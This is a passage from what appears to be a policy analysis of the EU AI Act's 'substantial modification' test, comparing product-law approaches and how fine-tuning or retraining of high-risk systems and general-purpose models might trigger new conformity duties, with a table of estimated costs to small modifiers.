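Other laws use versions of this test. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the test under the Machinery Regulation is whether an unforeseen change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, while the test under the Cyber Resilience Act is whether a change affects compliance with that Act's security requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 3(23) of the AI Act uses a test like the Cyber Resilience Act's for AI systems. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the AI Act's requirements. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

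The test is hard to apply even to systems with a clear purpose. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants, then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether retraining the software on the past year's applications would also count, although this could change how accurate it is for different groups of applicants. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case where fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold, so even a measured change of that size doesn't settle whether a modification is substantial.

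CERRE recommends that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as regulators have done for software in medical devices. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. CERRE's report, which had support or input from member companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns against a definition so broad that companies avoid improving their products.

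A company may be able to avoid any test that depends on the type of change. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company could adapt a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

### Why the product-law test fits general-purpose models poorly

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose that a modifier could change. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the other trigger in Article 3(23), a change that affects compliance, does little to show whether a model is new. CERRE notes that the test compares a modified product with an assessed original, but general-purpose AI systems usually have no conformity assessment to serve as the baseline.

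The Blue Guide's wording is easier to adapt, because hazards can change even if a product has no fixed purpose. On that test, the translation model is probably not new, because it performs differently but poses the same hazards. The virology model is new if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change. An original developer that had fine-tuned its own model on virology before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have foreseen it, so responsibility would arguably stay with that developer. This works well for abilities the base model already had. But the developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP may never have assessed such risks, in which case the modifier has no assessment to compare its model against.

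American medical device regulation offers a way to define in advance which changes count as foreseen. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a device. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains, the manufacturer may then retrain the device without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets the agreed criteria. A model developer could similarly publish the kinds of fine-tuning it had assessed and the tests a modified version must pass. This would resemble the Code of Practice's condition that a model score no higher than a reference model, but modifiers could use it without knowing everything about the base model. However, developers cannot yet predict how much someone else's training will change a model, so the decision would have to rest mainly on the tests.

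Under the product-law test, the modifier would need the original developer's risk assessment, which is seldom public in full. For high-risk systems, the Act generally requires the original provider to share necessary information with a new provider, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. That duty doesn't extend to the makers of modified general-purpose models. A small firm might therefore have to assess the base model itself, which would make this the most expensive test for it. However, the Blue Guide lets a new manufacturer reuse results on aspects it has not changed.

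The table compares the results for a small modifier. The costs are rough estimates.

| Test | Virology model | Translation model | What the modifier needs | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third test | Not new | New | Both compute figures | Almost nothing |
| Capability profile | Probably not new | Depends on the threshold | Answers from both models | Hundreds of dollars |
| CAPA on virology questions | Probably new | Probably not new | A virology test and answers from both models | Low, if somebody else supplies the test |
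| Compute plus consequence scanning | New, with systemic-risk duties | New, with ordinary duties | Knowledge of its own data, and the base model for any tests | Days of staff time, or much more with testing |
| Blue Guide test | New, if the original assessment did not foresee the change | Probably not new | The original risk assessment | Potentially very high |
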